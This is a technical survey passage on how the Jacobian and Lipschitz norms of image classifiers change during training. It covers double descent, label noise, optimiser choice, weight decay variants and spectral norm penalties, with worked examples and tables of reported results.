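Much of the early growth in the spectral norm is unavoidable. Before training, the logits barely depend on the input, so the network has to become steeper to separate the classes. The later growth is harder to interpret, because part of it can come from the loss function alone.

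Image classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two labels and a margin $M$ in favour of the correct one, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-M}\right).$$

The loss is positive for every finite margin, so training never reduces it to zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss on every example and multiplies the Jacobian norm by the same number.

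In the small ReLU network at (1, 0.5), the margin is 2, the norm is 3.414 and the loss is 0.127 if the first label is correct. Doubling the weights of the last layer raises the margin to 4 and the norm to 6.83, and lowers the loss to 0.018. As in the rescaling objection, the predictions and adversarial examples stay the same. Reducing a two-label loss from 0.01 to 0.001 requires raising the margin from 4.6 to 6.9. If the network does this by scaling its logits, its norm rises by 50 percent and its robustness doesn't change.

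Output scaling cannot explain all the growth in the norm. Squared-error loss compares the outputs with fixed targets of 0 and 1, so larger outputs bring no advantage. Khromov and Singh found that the norm still grew throughout training with this loss and ended only marginally lower than with cross-entropy. Training therefore changes the shape of the function as well as its scale, and the norm alone does not show how much each change contributes.

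Instead of training every network for a fixed number of epochs, Khromov and Singh usually stopped each one when the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights fell to a length of 0.01, or at a maximum number of epochs. This makes networks that train at different speeds easier to compare, because it brings them to a similar stage of training. They also set a minimum number of epochs, because the gradient is often small at the start of training too.

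### Theories of the growth

Khromov and Singh also derive an upper bound that grows in proportion to the number of training steps. If the gradient norms are bounded, each step can change the weights, and hence the outputs, by only a limited amount. However, their inequality bounds the difference between the outputs at two inputs, not the ratio of that difference to the distance between the inputs. Two nearly identical inputs could still have outputs that far apart, so the argument does not bound the Lipschitz constant.

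*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) models the growth of the layer-product bound instead. The average gradient step can raise or lower the spectral norm of each weight matrix, and the random choice of batches makes the norm fluctuate. This randomness also pushes the norm upwards on average. If a random change to the weights $W$ is equally likely to be $E$ or $-E$, the average of $\|W+E\|_2$ and $\|W-E\|_2$ is never less than $\|W\|_2$. The model does not describe the Jacobian at data points, and Luo and colleagues still regard how Lipschitz continuity evolves during training as an open problem.

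### Width and double descent

The test error of a neural network often rises as the network approaches the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then falls again as the network grows further. This pattern, called double descent, differs from the prediction in classical statistics that a model with too many parameters fits accidental features of its training data and does badly on new data.

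The Jacobian norm follows the same pattern. The table compares the number of training images, 50,000, with the sizes of the six CIFAR-10 networks that Khromov and Singh attacked with PGD. Each norm is the maximum over the unaltered images in a single run.

| Channels in first layer | Weights | Weights per training image | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 0.20 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 0.39 | 634 |
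| 10 | 38,870 | 0.78 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 3.1 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 6.9 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 12.2 | 106 |

The norm is seven times as large at width 10 as at width 40. The theoretical threshold, one weight per training image, lies between widths 11 and 12. Networks below the threshold cannot fit all the images and learn a simpler function. Networks near it can only just fit them, and the function they learn has to change sharply to do so. Wider networks can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother function.

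Khromov and Singh saw the same shape in fully connected networks, in vision transformers and on other image datasets, usually with four runs per width. The peak's position depends on the loss. With ten classes, they put the threshold at one weight per example for cross-entropy and ten for squared error. On MNIST1D, these thresholds correspond to widths of 80 and 800, so a network with 256 hidden units is past the threshold for cross-entropy but short of it for squared error.

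They connect the norm to the test error by splitting the squared test error into bias and variance. The bias is the error of the average prediction over many random initialisations, and the variance is how much single networks differ from that average. In their measurements, the bias was almost constant across widths, and the variance produced the peak. They prove an upper bound on the variance that grows with the squares of the Lipschitz constants, so a small constant limits the variance, but a large one need not increase it.

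The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains the second descent by assuming that the Lipschitz constant of large networks does not grow with their size. Under this assumption, the range of functions that such networks can represent stops growing even as weights are added. The measured norms support this assumption.

### An independent measurement and the curvature of the loss

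Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, independently found the same peak. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s at 64 widths on CIFAR images, without weight decay or batch normalisation, and in some cases changed up to 20 percent of the training labels at random. They measured the root mean square of the pointwise norm over the training set, which is never larger than the maximum that Khromov and Singh report. This measure also peaked near the threshold when computed on test images and on random noise.

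They also tracked the norm during training on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent random labels. In networks well below the threshold, the norm levelled off early, while many training errors remained. Networks near the threshold took a long time to fit the data, and their norm rose throughout. Much wider networks fitted the data quickly, and their norm then rose only slowly. Extra training therefore raises the norm most at intermediate widths.

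Gamba and colleagues link the norm to the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$. Let $G$ be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the result. The input Jacobian is then $GW_1$, and the derivative of the logits with respect to the entries of $W_1$ has spectral norm $\|G\|_2\|x\|_2$. It follows that

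$$\|J(x)\|_2 \le \frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|_2,$$

where $\nabla_\theta f$ is the derivative of the logits with respect to all the weights. If small changes to the weights have little effect on the logits, so do small changes to the input, provided that $W_1$ is not too large.

For a single-output network that fits the training data perfectly under the squared-error loss, the curvatures of the loss in all weight directions sum to the average of $\|\nabla_\theta f\|_2^2$ over the training set. A flat minimum therefore limits the Jacobian norm at the training points. The theorem by Gamba and colleagues applies near a minimum and bounds a related quantity, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

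In their experiments, the curvature and the Jacobian norm both peaked near the threshold. But the networks were image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, and with that loss the curvature also shrinks as the predictions become more confident. Multiplying the logits by a large number can flatten the minimum while raising the Jacobian norm, so the link between curvature and Jacobian norm is more reliable for comparing networks of different widths than for comparing early and late stages of training.

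The learning rate, which sets the length of each step, matters through the same link. Suppose the loss has curvature $h$ along one direction and the weight is a distance $w$ from the minimum. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes this distance to $(1-\eta h)w$, so the distance shrinks only if $h$ is less than $2/\eta$. Large learning rates therefore rule out sharply curved minima. Khromov and Singh used the same learning rate for all widths in a sweep and left the effect of large learning rates to later work.

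### Label noise

Wrong labels make the training data harder to fit. Khromov and Singh shuffled from 0 to 100 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels, in steps of ten points, and trained networks of 15 widths on each version. For every percentage of shuffled labels, the norm rose and then fell as width increased. At a fixed width, shuffling more labels first raised the norm and then lowered it.

They explain the reversal with an example. Suppose the label is 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$, and noise replaces all the labels with random ones. If a network can memorise the labels, its output has to jump between neighbouring points. A network that cannot memorise them does best by predicting 0 everywhere, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 0. A low norm on noisy data can thus mean that the network has learned nothing.

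Label noise also moves the peak in test error towards wider networks, so a network that is well past the threshold on clean labels may be close to it on noisy ones. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that more noise makes the peak higher. In some tasks the peak appears only with noise. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) found double descent in the test error of networks trained to tell handwritten threes from fives when 20 percent of the labels were wrong, but not when the labels were clean.

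### Depth and the amount of data

Adding layers raises a network's norm after training but lowers it before training. In the MNIST1D networks whose trained maximum grew about fourfold with each doubling of depth, the initial maximum fell by a factor of about 5.7. Measurements on untrained networks would therefore rank these architectures in the wrong order.

The norm also grows with the number of training examples. Khromov and Singh trained the network with 256 hidden units on 100, 500, 1,000 and 4,000 MNIST1D examples. Their fitted trend implies that the norm was about four times as large with the largest set as with the smallest. Novak and colleagues found that the norm fell when they trained with shifted copies of the images, but they used a different norm, and shifted copies add fewer new details to fit than new images do.

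### SGD and adaptive optimisers

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, which gives every weight its own step size. On MNIST1D, Adam reached the stopping point after 1,100 epochs, while SGD took 83,000. Khromov and Singh found much larger norms with Adam than with SGD, both at the same epoch and at the end of each run. They suggest this is because Adam moves the weights further from their starting values.

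Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared the robustness of the resulting networks on seven image collections. They used a small convolutional network for the two simplest collections and a ResNet18 for the others. All networks trained for 200 epochs without weight decay or batch normalisation, and the learning rate for each optimiser was the one with the best validation accuracy. They then tested the networks under random noise and under attacks that limited either the Euclidean or the maximum norm. The CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, were:

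| Accuracy or bound | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Random noise, variance 0.007 | 68.7% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Attack, Euclidean norm 0.2 | 37.6% | 29.6% | 25.5% |
| Attack, maximum norm 2/255 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Attack, maximum norm 4/255 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Layer-product bound | 26.8 | 28.7 | 37.8 |

The three networks are about equally accurate on unaltered images, but the one trained with SGD withstands small perturbations better. None of them is robust by current standards, since perturbations with a maximum norm of 4/255, half the usual test distance, make all three misclassify almost every image. Ma and colleagues describe SGD as the most robust optimiser on every dataset and for every kind of perturbation, but their detailed results contain a few exceptions, mostly for weak perturbations. On CIFAR-100, for example,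 the network trained with RMSProp kept 28.9 percent accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 0.1, compared with 28.5 percent for the one trained with SGD.

The gap also appeared with batch normalisation and on audio recordings, and it was weaker in a pretrained vision transformer where only the final layers were trained. Adding momentum to SGD, which makes each step partly continue the previous ones, had little effect.

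Ma and colleagues trace the gap to patterns in the input that the task does not need. They describe images as sums of waves of different frequencies. Removing more than half of these waves from the training images, either the weakest or those with the highest frequencies, had little effect on test accuracy. A network can therefore respond to the unneeded waves in many ways without changing its training loss. Low-frequency noise hurt all three kinds of network about equally, but higher-frequency noise did much more damage to those trained with Adam or RMSProp.

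They then analyse a linear model with weights $w$ and squared-error loss, trained on inputs from which some frequencies are entirely absent. If the model fits the data perfectly, its expected loss under the worst perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

Any weight on an absent frequency increases this loss without improving the fit. Ordinary gradient descent leaves such weights at their starting values. The analysis approximates Adam with sign gradient descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry.

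With three inputs, the highest-frequency wave is proportional to (1, −2, 1). If this frequency is absent from the data, the gradient has no component along it. For example, the gradient (3, 1, −1) has none, since 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. But its signs are (1, 1, −1), and 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so a step of sign descent changes the weight on the absent frequency. In a simulation with three frequencies, gradient descent and sign descent both reached almost zero ordinary loss, but the worst-case loss was about 15 percent higher for sign descent.

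This explanation works because squared error fixes the scale of the outputs. In a classifier, a larger weight norm can also come from larger logits, which do not affect robustness. Ma and colleagues compare layer-product bounds for their neural networks, not Jacobian norms at data points. Networks trained with SGD had the smallest bound on all seven datasets, but the differences in the bound poorly predicted the gaps in robustness. On CIFAR-100, the bounds were 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, while top-five accuracy averaged over the perturbations was 55.7 percent for SGD and 45.3 percent for Adam.

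When an experiment changes both the optimiser and a constraint, its result can't be attributed to either one alone. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 was more robust than an equally accurate one with a bound of 7,618.8, but the first was trained with the Muon optimiser and a cap on singular values, and the second with AdamW and weight decay.

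## Weight decay

Most image classifiers train with weight decay, so the growth of the Jacobian norm during training usually competes with a steady shrinking of the weights. With weights $w$, loss $L$, learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\beta$, one step of SGD is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\,w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

A typical choice is $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.0005$, which multiplies every weight by 0.99995 at each step.

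### From smaller weights to a smaller Jacobian

Under SGD, this step is the same as gradient descent on the loss plus an L2 penalty, which is $\beta/2$ times the sum of all squared weights. The sum of a weight matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values, so decay pushes all the singular values down, including the largest.

In the small ReLU network, the squared entries of the first weight matrix sum to 4, and its squared singular values are 3 and 1. The squared entries of the second matrix sum to 10, and its squared singular values are 6 and 4. The layer-product bound is $\sqrt{3}\cdot\sqrt{6} = 4.243$. Multiplying both matrices by 0.9 lowers the bound to 3.437.

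The sum of squared weights also limits the Jacobian directly. For a ReLU network with $l$ weight matrices whose squared entries add up to $S$,

$$\|J(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{l}\|W_i\|_F \;\le\; \left(\frac{S}{l}\right)^{l/2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the ReLU masks can only remove rows or columns, and the second because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) uses a stronger form, in which $S/l$ is an upper bound on the sum of the Jacobian's singular values, each raised to the power $2/l$. For the small network, $S/l$ is 7, and the singular values on its steepest piece are 4 and 2, which add up to 6.

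These limits apply at every input, so decay constrains the network even at inputs where nobody has measured it. Reducing $S$ tightens the limits more in deeper networks. In a network with ten layers, halving $S$ divides the right-hand side by 32.

### How the weights can shrink without the Jacobian

The upper bound on the Jacobian's spectral norm can fall without the norm itself falling. In the small network, multiplying the incoming weights and the bias of the first and third hidden units by $\sqrt{2}$ and dividing their outgoing weights by $\sqrt{2}$ leaves the network's function unchanged. But it lowers $S$ from 14 to 12 and the layer product from 4.243 to 4. Weight decay favours this kind of rebalancing, which can account for part of any drop in the weight norms or the layer product.

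The Jacobian norm can also fall without any gain in robustness, through smaller logits. Suppose training can only change a factor $s$ that multiplies the logits of a two-label network, and every training example has a margin of 1 when $s = 1$. Training with an L2 penalty then minimises

$$\log(1+e^{-s}) + \frac{\beta}{2}s^2 .$$

Without weight decay, $s$ grows without bound. With $\beta = 0.001$ it stops growing at 5.2, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it stops at 3.4. The stronger decay lowers the Jacobian norm by 36 percent, but this only rescales the network and does not change its robustness.

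Weight decay lowers the Jacobian in a useful way when some input directions never vary in the training data. In the linear model of Ma and colleagues, gradient descent leaves the weights for these directions at their starting values, while decay slowly shrinks them toward zero. If decay multiplies these weights by 0.99995 at each step and the learning rate stays constant, 2 percent of their starting value remains after 78,000 steps (200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128).

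### Layers with batch normalisation

Halving all the weights of a layer before batch normalisation also halves the features, their mean and their standard deviation, so the normalised values, the logits and the Jacobian don't change. A layer product that includes only the weight matrices would halve, even though the function is the same.

Weight decay still affects such networks by changing how they train. The loss does not depend on the length of a layer's weight vector $w$, so its gradient is perpendicular to $w$, and every gradient step makes $w$ longer. Doubling the length of $w$ halves the gradient, and a step half as long on a vector twice as long turns it by only a quarter of the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to $\eta/\|w\|_2^2$, and decay raises it by keeping the weights short.

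Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested this explanation on CIFAR-100 using a ResNet32 with batch normalisation in every layer except the last. Without decay, the weights grew, which reduced the first layer's effective learning rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs. With decay, the effective learning rate stayed roughly constant between the scheduled reductions.

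They then applied decay to only some layers. Decay on the last layer, the only one where it limits what the network can compute, made little difference to test accuracy. Decay on the convolutional layers accounted for most of the gain. Finally, they trained a network without decay and, after each epoch, rescaled each layer's weights to the length they had at that epoch in a network trained with decay. The rescaling does not change the network's predictions at that moment, but it closed almost all of the gap in test accuracy between the two networks. Adding decay to the last layer closed the rest.

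These experiments measured accuracy rather than the Jacobian, but they imply that comparing decay strengths in a network with batch normalisation mostly means comparing learning rates. Large learning rates keep training from settling in sharply curved minima, and work by Gamba and colleagues suggests that this can lower the Jacobian norm. In the last layer, decay still shrinks the logits directly.

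### Decay and the L2 penalty are different under Adam

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix $C$ before each step. For Adam, $C$ is diagonal and contains the recent size of each weight's gradient. An L2 penalty adds $\beta w$ to the gradient, so the optimiser rescales the shrinking as well:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,C^{-1}\big(\nabla L(w_t) + \beta w_t\big).$$

True weight decay leaves the shrinking alone:

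$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\beta)\,w_t - \eta\,C^{-1}\nabla L(w_t).$$

With SGD, $C$ is the identity and the two updates are the same. With Adam, they differ. Suppose two weights equal 1, their recent gradient sizes are 10 and 0.1, and $\eta\beta = 0.001$. Decay shrinks both weights by 0.001, while the L2 penalty shrinks the first by 0.0001 and the second by 0.01, so the penalty has little effect on weights with large gradients. AdamW is Adam with true decay. Zhang and colleagues found that decay gave better test accuracy than the penalty wherever the two differ, which agrees with an earlier result by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter. In a paper that uses Adam, "weight decay" may refer to either update, and the two can produce different networks at the same nominal strength.

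### K-FAC and the Frobenius norm

K-FAC is a second-order optimiser, which means that its matrix $C$ approximates the curvature of the loss. In one version, $C$ approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix, the average over inputs of $J_w^\top J_w$, where $J_w$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights. If one treats $C$ as fixed, a decay step is the step K-FAC would take to reduce $\frac{\beta}{2}w^\top C w$. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a linear network without biases, whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations,

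$$w^\top C\,w = l\,\|J\|_F^2,$$

where $l$ is the number of weight matrices.

The proof uses the fact that a linear network's output is the product of its weight matrices and the input. Multiplying the derivative with respect to one layer's weights by those weights therefore gives the output $f(x)$. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so the $l$ layers together contribute $l$ times the average of $\|f(x)\|_2^2$. Since $f(x) = Jx$, this average over such inputs is the squared Frobenius norm of $J$.

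The smallest case is $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, with Jacobian $w_1w_2$. The weights (4, 0.5) and $(\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{2})$ both give a Jacobian of 2. Under SGD, decay reduces the sum of squared weights, which is 16.25 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Under K-FAC, it reduces a quantity that is 8 for both. Decay can therefore lower the sum under SGD by rebalancing the layers, whereas under K-FAC it has to reduce the Jacobian.

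The theorem does not cover real classifiers, which are nonlinear and have strongly correlated input pixels. For ReLU networks without biases, Zhang and colleagues show that the exact Gauss–Newton matrix gives $l^2$ times the average squared length of the logits. Multiplying the logits by 0.1 reduces that quantity a hundredfold without changing any prediction, so the rescaling objection applies too.

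They tested the connection on fully connected networks for MNIST and on convolutional networks of 11 to 19 layers for CIFAR-10, all trained to 100% training accuracy. The K-FAC norm correlated strongly with the squared Frobenius norm of the input Jacobian, and both correlated with the gap between training and test loss. They also measured the Jacobian at the end of training with and without weight decay. The accuracies below come from their CIFAR-10 runs without batch normalisation or data augmentation.

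| Network and optimiser | Squared Frobenius norm, no decay | With decay | Test accuracy, no decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SGD | 564 | 142 | 83.20% | 84.87% |
| VGG16, K-FAC | 498 | 51.44 | 83.85% | 89.81% |
| ResNet32, SGD | 2,765 | 1,074 | 85.47% | 86.63% |
| ResNet32, K-FAC | 2,115 | 64.16 | 85.24% | 90.64% |

Weight decay did not reduce accuracy in any of these runs. With SGD, it reduced the squared norm by a factor of 4.0 for VGG16 and 2.6 for ResNet32. With K-FAC, the factors were 9.7 and 33, respectively. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and decay strength separately for each optimiser, so part of the difference between SGD and K-FAC may come from different amounts of decay.

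These are squared Frobenius norms, and squaring exaggerates the drop. For VGG16 with SGD, the Frobenius norm itself fell from 23.7 to 11.9. With ten labels, the Frobenius norm determines the spectral norm only to within a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, so the spectral norm for VGG16 with SGD is between 7.5 and 23.7 without decay and between 3.8 and 11.9 with it. These ranges overlap, so the spectral norm may not have fallen. The ranges are separate only for ResNet32 with K-FAC, where they are 14.5 to 46.0 without decay and 2.5 to 8.0 with it.

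Zhang and colleagues also found that weight decay can help through a mechanism with no direct connection to the Jacobian. K-FAC adds a small multiple of the identity, called damping, to its curvature matrix before inverting it. In a layer with batch normalisation, the curvature shrinks as the weights grow, so without decay the damping eventually dominates and K-FAC behaves like a first-order method. Decay prevents this, which explains why it improved K-FAC's accuracy even in layers where the length of the weights has no effect on the predictions.

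### Increasing the strength of decay

Khromov and Singh trained a ResNet20 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, varying only the decay strength, with values of 0, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0025. The largest spectral norm at the training images fell as decay increased, with some noise. This is the most direct evidence that decay lowers the spectral norm. The weight lengths of most layers in this architecture do not affect the function, so the fall must come from a different course of training, smaller logits, or both. Khromov and Singh report the Lipschitz bounds for this sweep but no accuracies or attacks, so the effects of the reduction on accuracy and robustness are unknown.

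*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* reports all three quantities for a small network on handwritten digits. Certified accuracy here is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation of Euclidean length up to 1. The proofs use interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through each layer. An image is certified if the lower bound on the correct logit exceeds the upper bound on every other logit.

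| Decay strength | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
| 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

The strongest decay lowered the constant by 61 percent, raised certified accuracy by 25.8 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Rescaling cannot explain the gain in certified accuracy, because multiplying all the logits by the same factor scales the ranges and the gaps between them equally. Part of the gain may still come from tighter ranges rather than a more robust network, since interval bound propagation often fails to prove robustness that exists. An attack on the same networks would have shown how much of the gain came from tighter ranges.

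These certificates cannot have come from the constants, because with a constant of 40.1 the margin formula certifies a radius of 1 only for images with a margin above 56.7. The constant also ranks networks poorly across architectures. The results without decay match those of a network with four layers of width 128 in the same paper. A two-layer network of that width, trained without decay, reached 94.2 percent clean and 86.4 percent certified accuracy with a constant of 76.0. Both accuracies are slightly higher than those of the four-layer network with the strongest decay, although the constant is almost twice as large.

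Changing the size of the initial weights produces a similar mismatch between the constant and certified accuracy. Starting the four-layer network with weights 0.3 times the standard size left the constant almost unchanged, at 99.7 compared with 102.5, but raised certified accuracy from 58.3 to 72.0 percent. Clean accuracy fell from 96.5 to 92.8 percent.

### Fewer borders between linear pieces

Decay may also make the pointwise norm more informative about the region around an input. The norm measured at an input is valid further away when there are fewer borders between linear pieces nearby. Patel and Montúfar define local complexity as the density of these borders around the data, averaged over small random changes to the biases.

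In networks with 1,000 hidden units trained on part of MNIST with several decay strengths, local complexity dropped late in training, and it dropped earlier with stronger decay. At the end of training, stronger decay generally went with lower complexity. A straight line fitted against $\log(1/\beta)$, the form of the theoretical bound, explained about 70 percent of the variation. The bound is informal because it assumes a result about how weights grow late in training, and that result requires networks smoother than ReLU networks.

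In other runs from the same work, the average gradient norm at the data did not always fall as networks became more robust. When four-layer networks started from weights twice the usual size, local complexity and the gradient norm both fell late in training while accuracy under attack rose. With the usual initial weights, accuracy under attack still rose as local complexity fell, but the gradient norm no longer fell with it and sometimes increased.

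### Accuracy under attack

Weight decay has the clearest effect on robustness in a linear classifier. The classifier's gradient is its weight vector $w$ at every input, so an L2 penalty on $w$ is exactly a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm. Galloway and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, using a max-norm perturbation of 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. For a linear classifier, this one-step method is the strongest possible attack of that size.

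Ian Goodfellow and others had earlier reported that an ordinary linear classifier with a 1.6 percent error rate on unaltered images had a 99 percent error rate under this attack. Galloway and colleagues reduced the error under attack to 59 percent with an L2 penalty, while the error on unaltered images rose to 4 percent. Much of the reduction came from their initial weights, the average image of a three minus the average image of a seven, which by themselves lowered the error under attack by 39 points. But a strong L2 penalty with random initial weights reached 64 percent, also with about 4 percent error on unaltered images, so weight decay can find a similar solution without the special initial weights. Without enough decay, the classifier also gives weight to noisy pixels that help it fit the last few training images.

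Penalising the sum of absolute weights instead of the sum of squares gave 43 percent errors under attack, with the same accuracy on unaltered images. This fits the attack used, because the sum of absolute weights determines how far a maximum-norm attack can move the output. Training on attacked images lowered the error further, to about 29 percent, with about 4 percent errors on unaltered images. However, setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced that classifier's accuracy to chance, while the one with an L2 penalty lost accuracy more gradually.

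The CIFAR-10 experiment used a four-layer network with 184,800 weights and no batch normalisation, trained with and without an L2 penalty of strength 0.001. In both cases, images perturbed by PGD were added after the first 50 epochs. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a maximum norm below 16/255, the penalty usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points, with the largest gain, 6.8 points, at 5/255. Beyond 16/255 the network without the penalty did better, but accuracy was by then only about 15 percent. The penalty also smoothed the filters in the first layer and reduced some unneeded ones to zero.

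Galloway and colleagues compared the small network with the much larger one that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images. The large network was more accurate on unaltered images and under small maximum-norm attacks. The small one was more accurate when they swapped many pixel values at random. With 26 percent of the values swapped, it classified 63.1 percent of the images correctly, compared with 31.7 percent for the large network. The networks differ in size as well as in decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of decay. None of these experiments measured a Jacobian norm on CIFAR-10.

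### Adaptive weight decay

Networks trained on attacked images often reach their best robust accuracy on new images before training ends and then get worse, a problem known as robust overfitting. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, found that strong decay prevents this decline but also stops the network from fitting the training data. Their remedy is to reset the decay strength at every step:

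$$\beta_t = \lambda\,\frac{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|_2}{\|w_t\|_2}.$$

The weight-decay part of each update is then a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the size of the part that comes from the loss. For example, if $\lambda = 0.022$, the gradient has length 0.5 and the weights have length 10, the decay strength is $0.022 \times 0.5 / 10 = 0.0011$. A running average smooths this value across steps. Decay is stronger when the loss gradient is large, such as when the network is fitting wrong or unusual labels late in training, and weaker where the loss is flat.

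They compared this with the best fixed decay strength they could find for each data set. All networks were trained on seven-step PGD examples. The last columns give accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a maximum norm of 8/255.

| Images | Weight norm, fixed | Adaptive | Clean accuracy, fixed | Adaptive | Under attack, fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.58 | 7.11 | 84.31% | 87.08% | 45.19% | 50.03% |
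| CIFAR-100 | 51.32 | 13.41 | 60.15% | 61.39% | 22.53% | 27.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.62 | 15.01 | 47.87% | 48.46% | 16.73% | 19.74% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 102.11 | 5.39 | 92.04% | 93.04% | 44.16% | 47.10% |
| FashionMNIST | 14.39 | 9.05 | 83.96% | 85.42% | 78.73% | 79.24% |
| Flowers | 19.94 | 13.87 | 90.98% | 90.39% | 32.35% | 39.22% |

Accuracy under attack rose on all six data sets, and clean accuracy fell only on Flowers, by 0.6 points. Both sets of networks were adversarially trained, so this gain is in addition to the gain from adversarial training. Also switching to an optimiser designed to find flat minima raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 29.54 percent under attack and 63.93 percent on clean images. With the same optimiser, a tuned fixed decay strength gave 26.38 and 62.24 percent.

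Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller weight norms may contribute to the gains. They report no Jacobian norms, and weight norms are a poor guide to the Jacobian here because the ResNet designs they used normally have batch normalisation. A higher effective learning rate could also explain the gains. On CIFAR-10 the weight norm was one-fifth as large, which would make the effective learning rate 25 times as high if every layer shrank equally.

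On four of the six data sets, the networks trained with adaptive decay also reached a lower fixed-decay training objective than the networks trained to minimise it. On those data sets, adaptive decay seems to have helped by leading to better solutions to the original problem, so its benefit cannot come only from penalising large weights more heavily.

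## Penalties and caps on the singular values of weights

Weight decay shrinks every singular value of a weight matrix by the same proportion, although the matrix's spectral norm depends only on the largest. Several other methods that act on the weights treat large and small singular values differently.

### The rules applied to one matrix

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

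Part $i$ takes the component of the input along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The methods below change the singular values and keep the directions. The table shows the result of one step of each method on a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.5. The learning rate times the penalty strength is $\tau = 0.1$, much larger than in real training, and the last three methods have a target spectral norm of 0.8.

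| Method | New value of $\sigma$ | Result | Share of the largest in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $\sigma$ | 3, 1, 0.5 | 67% |
| Weight decay | $(1-\tau)\sigma$ | 2.7, 0.9, 0.45 | 67% |
| Spectral norm penalty | $(1-\tau)\sigma$, largest only | 2.7, 1, 0.5 | 64% |
| Spectral weight decay | $\sigma - \tau$ | 2.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 69% |
| Spectral normalisation | $0.8\,\sigma/\sigma_1$ | 0.8, 0.27, 0.13 | 67% |
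| Spectral hammer | 0.8, largest only | 0.8, 1, 0.5 | 43% |
| Hard cap | $\min(\sigma, 0.8)$ | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 38% |

The three penalties produce very different matrices if the loss does not counteract them. After ten steps, weight decay leaves singular values of 1.05, 0.35 and 0.17, and the spectral norm penalty leaves 1.05, 1 and 0.5. Spectral weight decay leaves one singular value at 2 and reduces the other two to zero.

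The name "spectral weight decay" refers to two different penalties. Andriianov and colleagues use it for the rule in the table, which penalises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the spectral norm penalty.

### The spectral norm penalty

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell \sigma_1(W_\ell)^2$ to the loss, where $\sigma_1(W_\ell)$ is the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of layer $\ell$'s weight matrix. Let $v_1$ be the input direction that the layer stretches most and $u_1$ the output direction it maps to, as in the sum above. Differentiating the penalty by the layer's weights gives the matrix $\lambda \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, so a gradient step on the penalty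 shrinks only the largest singular value. They estimate $\sigma_1$, $u_1$ and $v_1$ by power iteration. One iteration per training step was enough, because the weights change little between steps and each iteration starts from the previous estimate.

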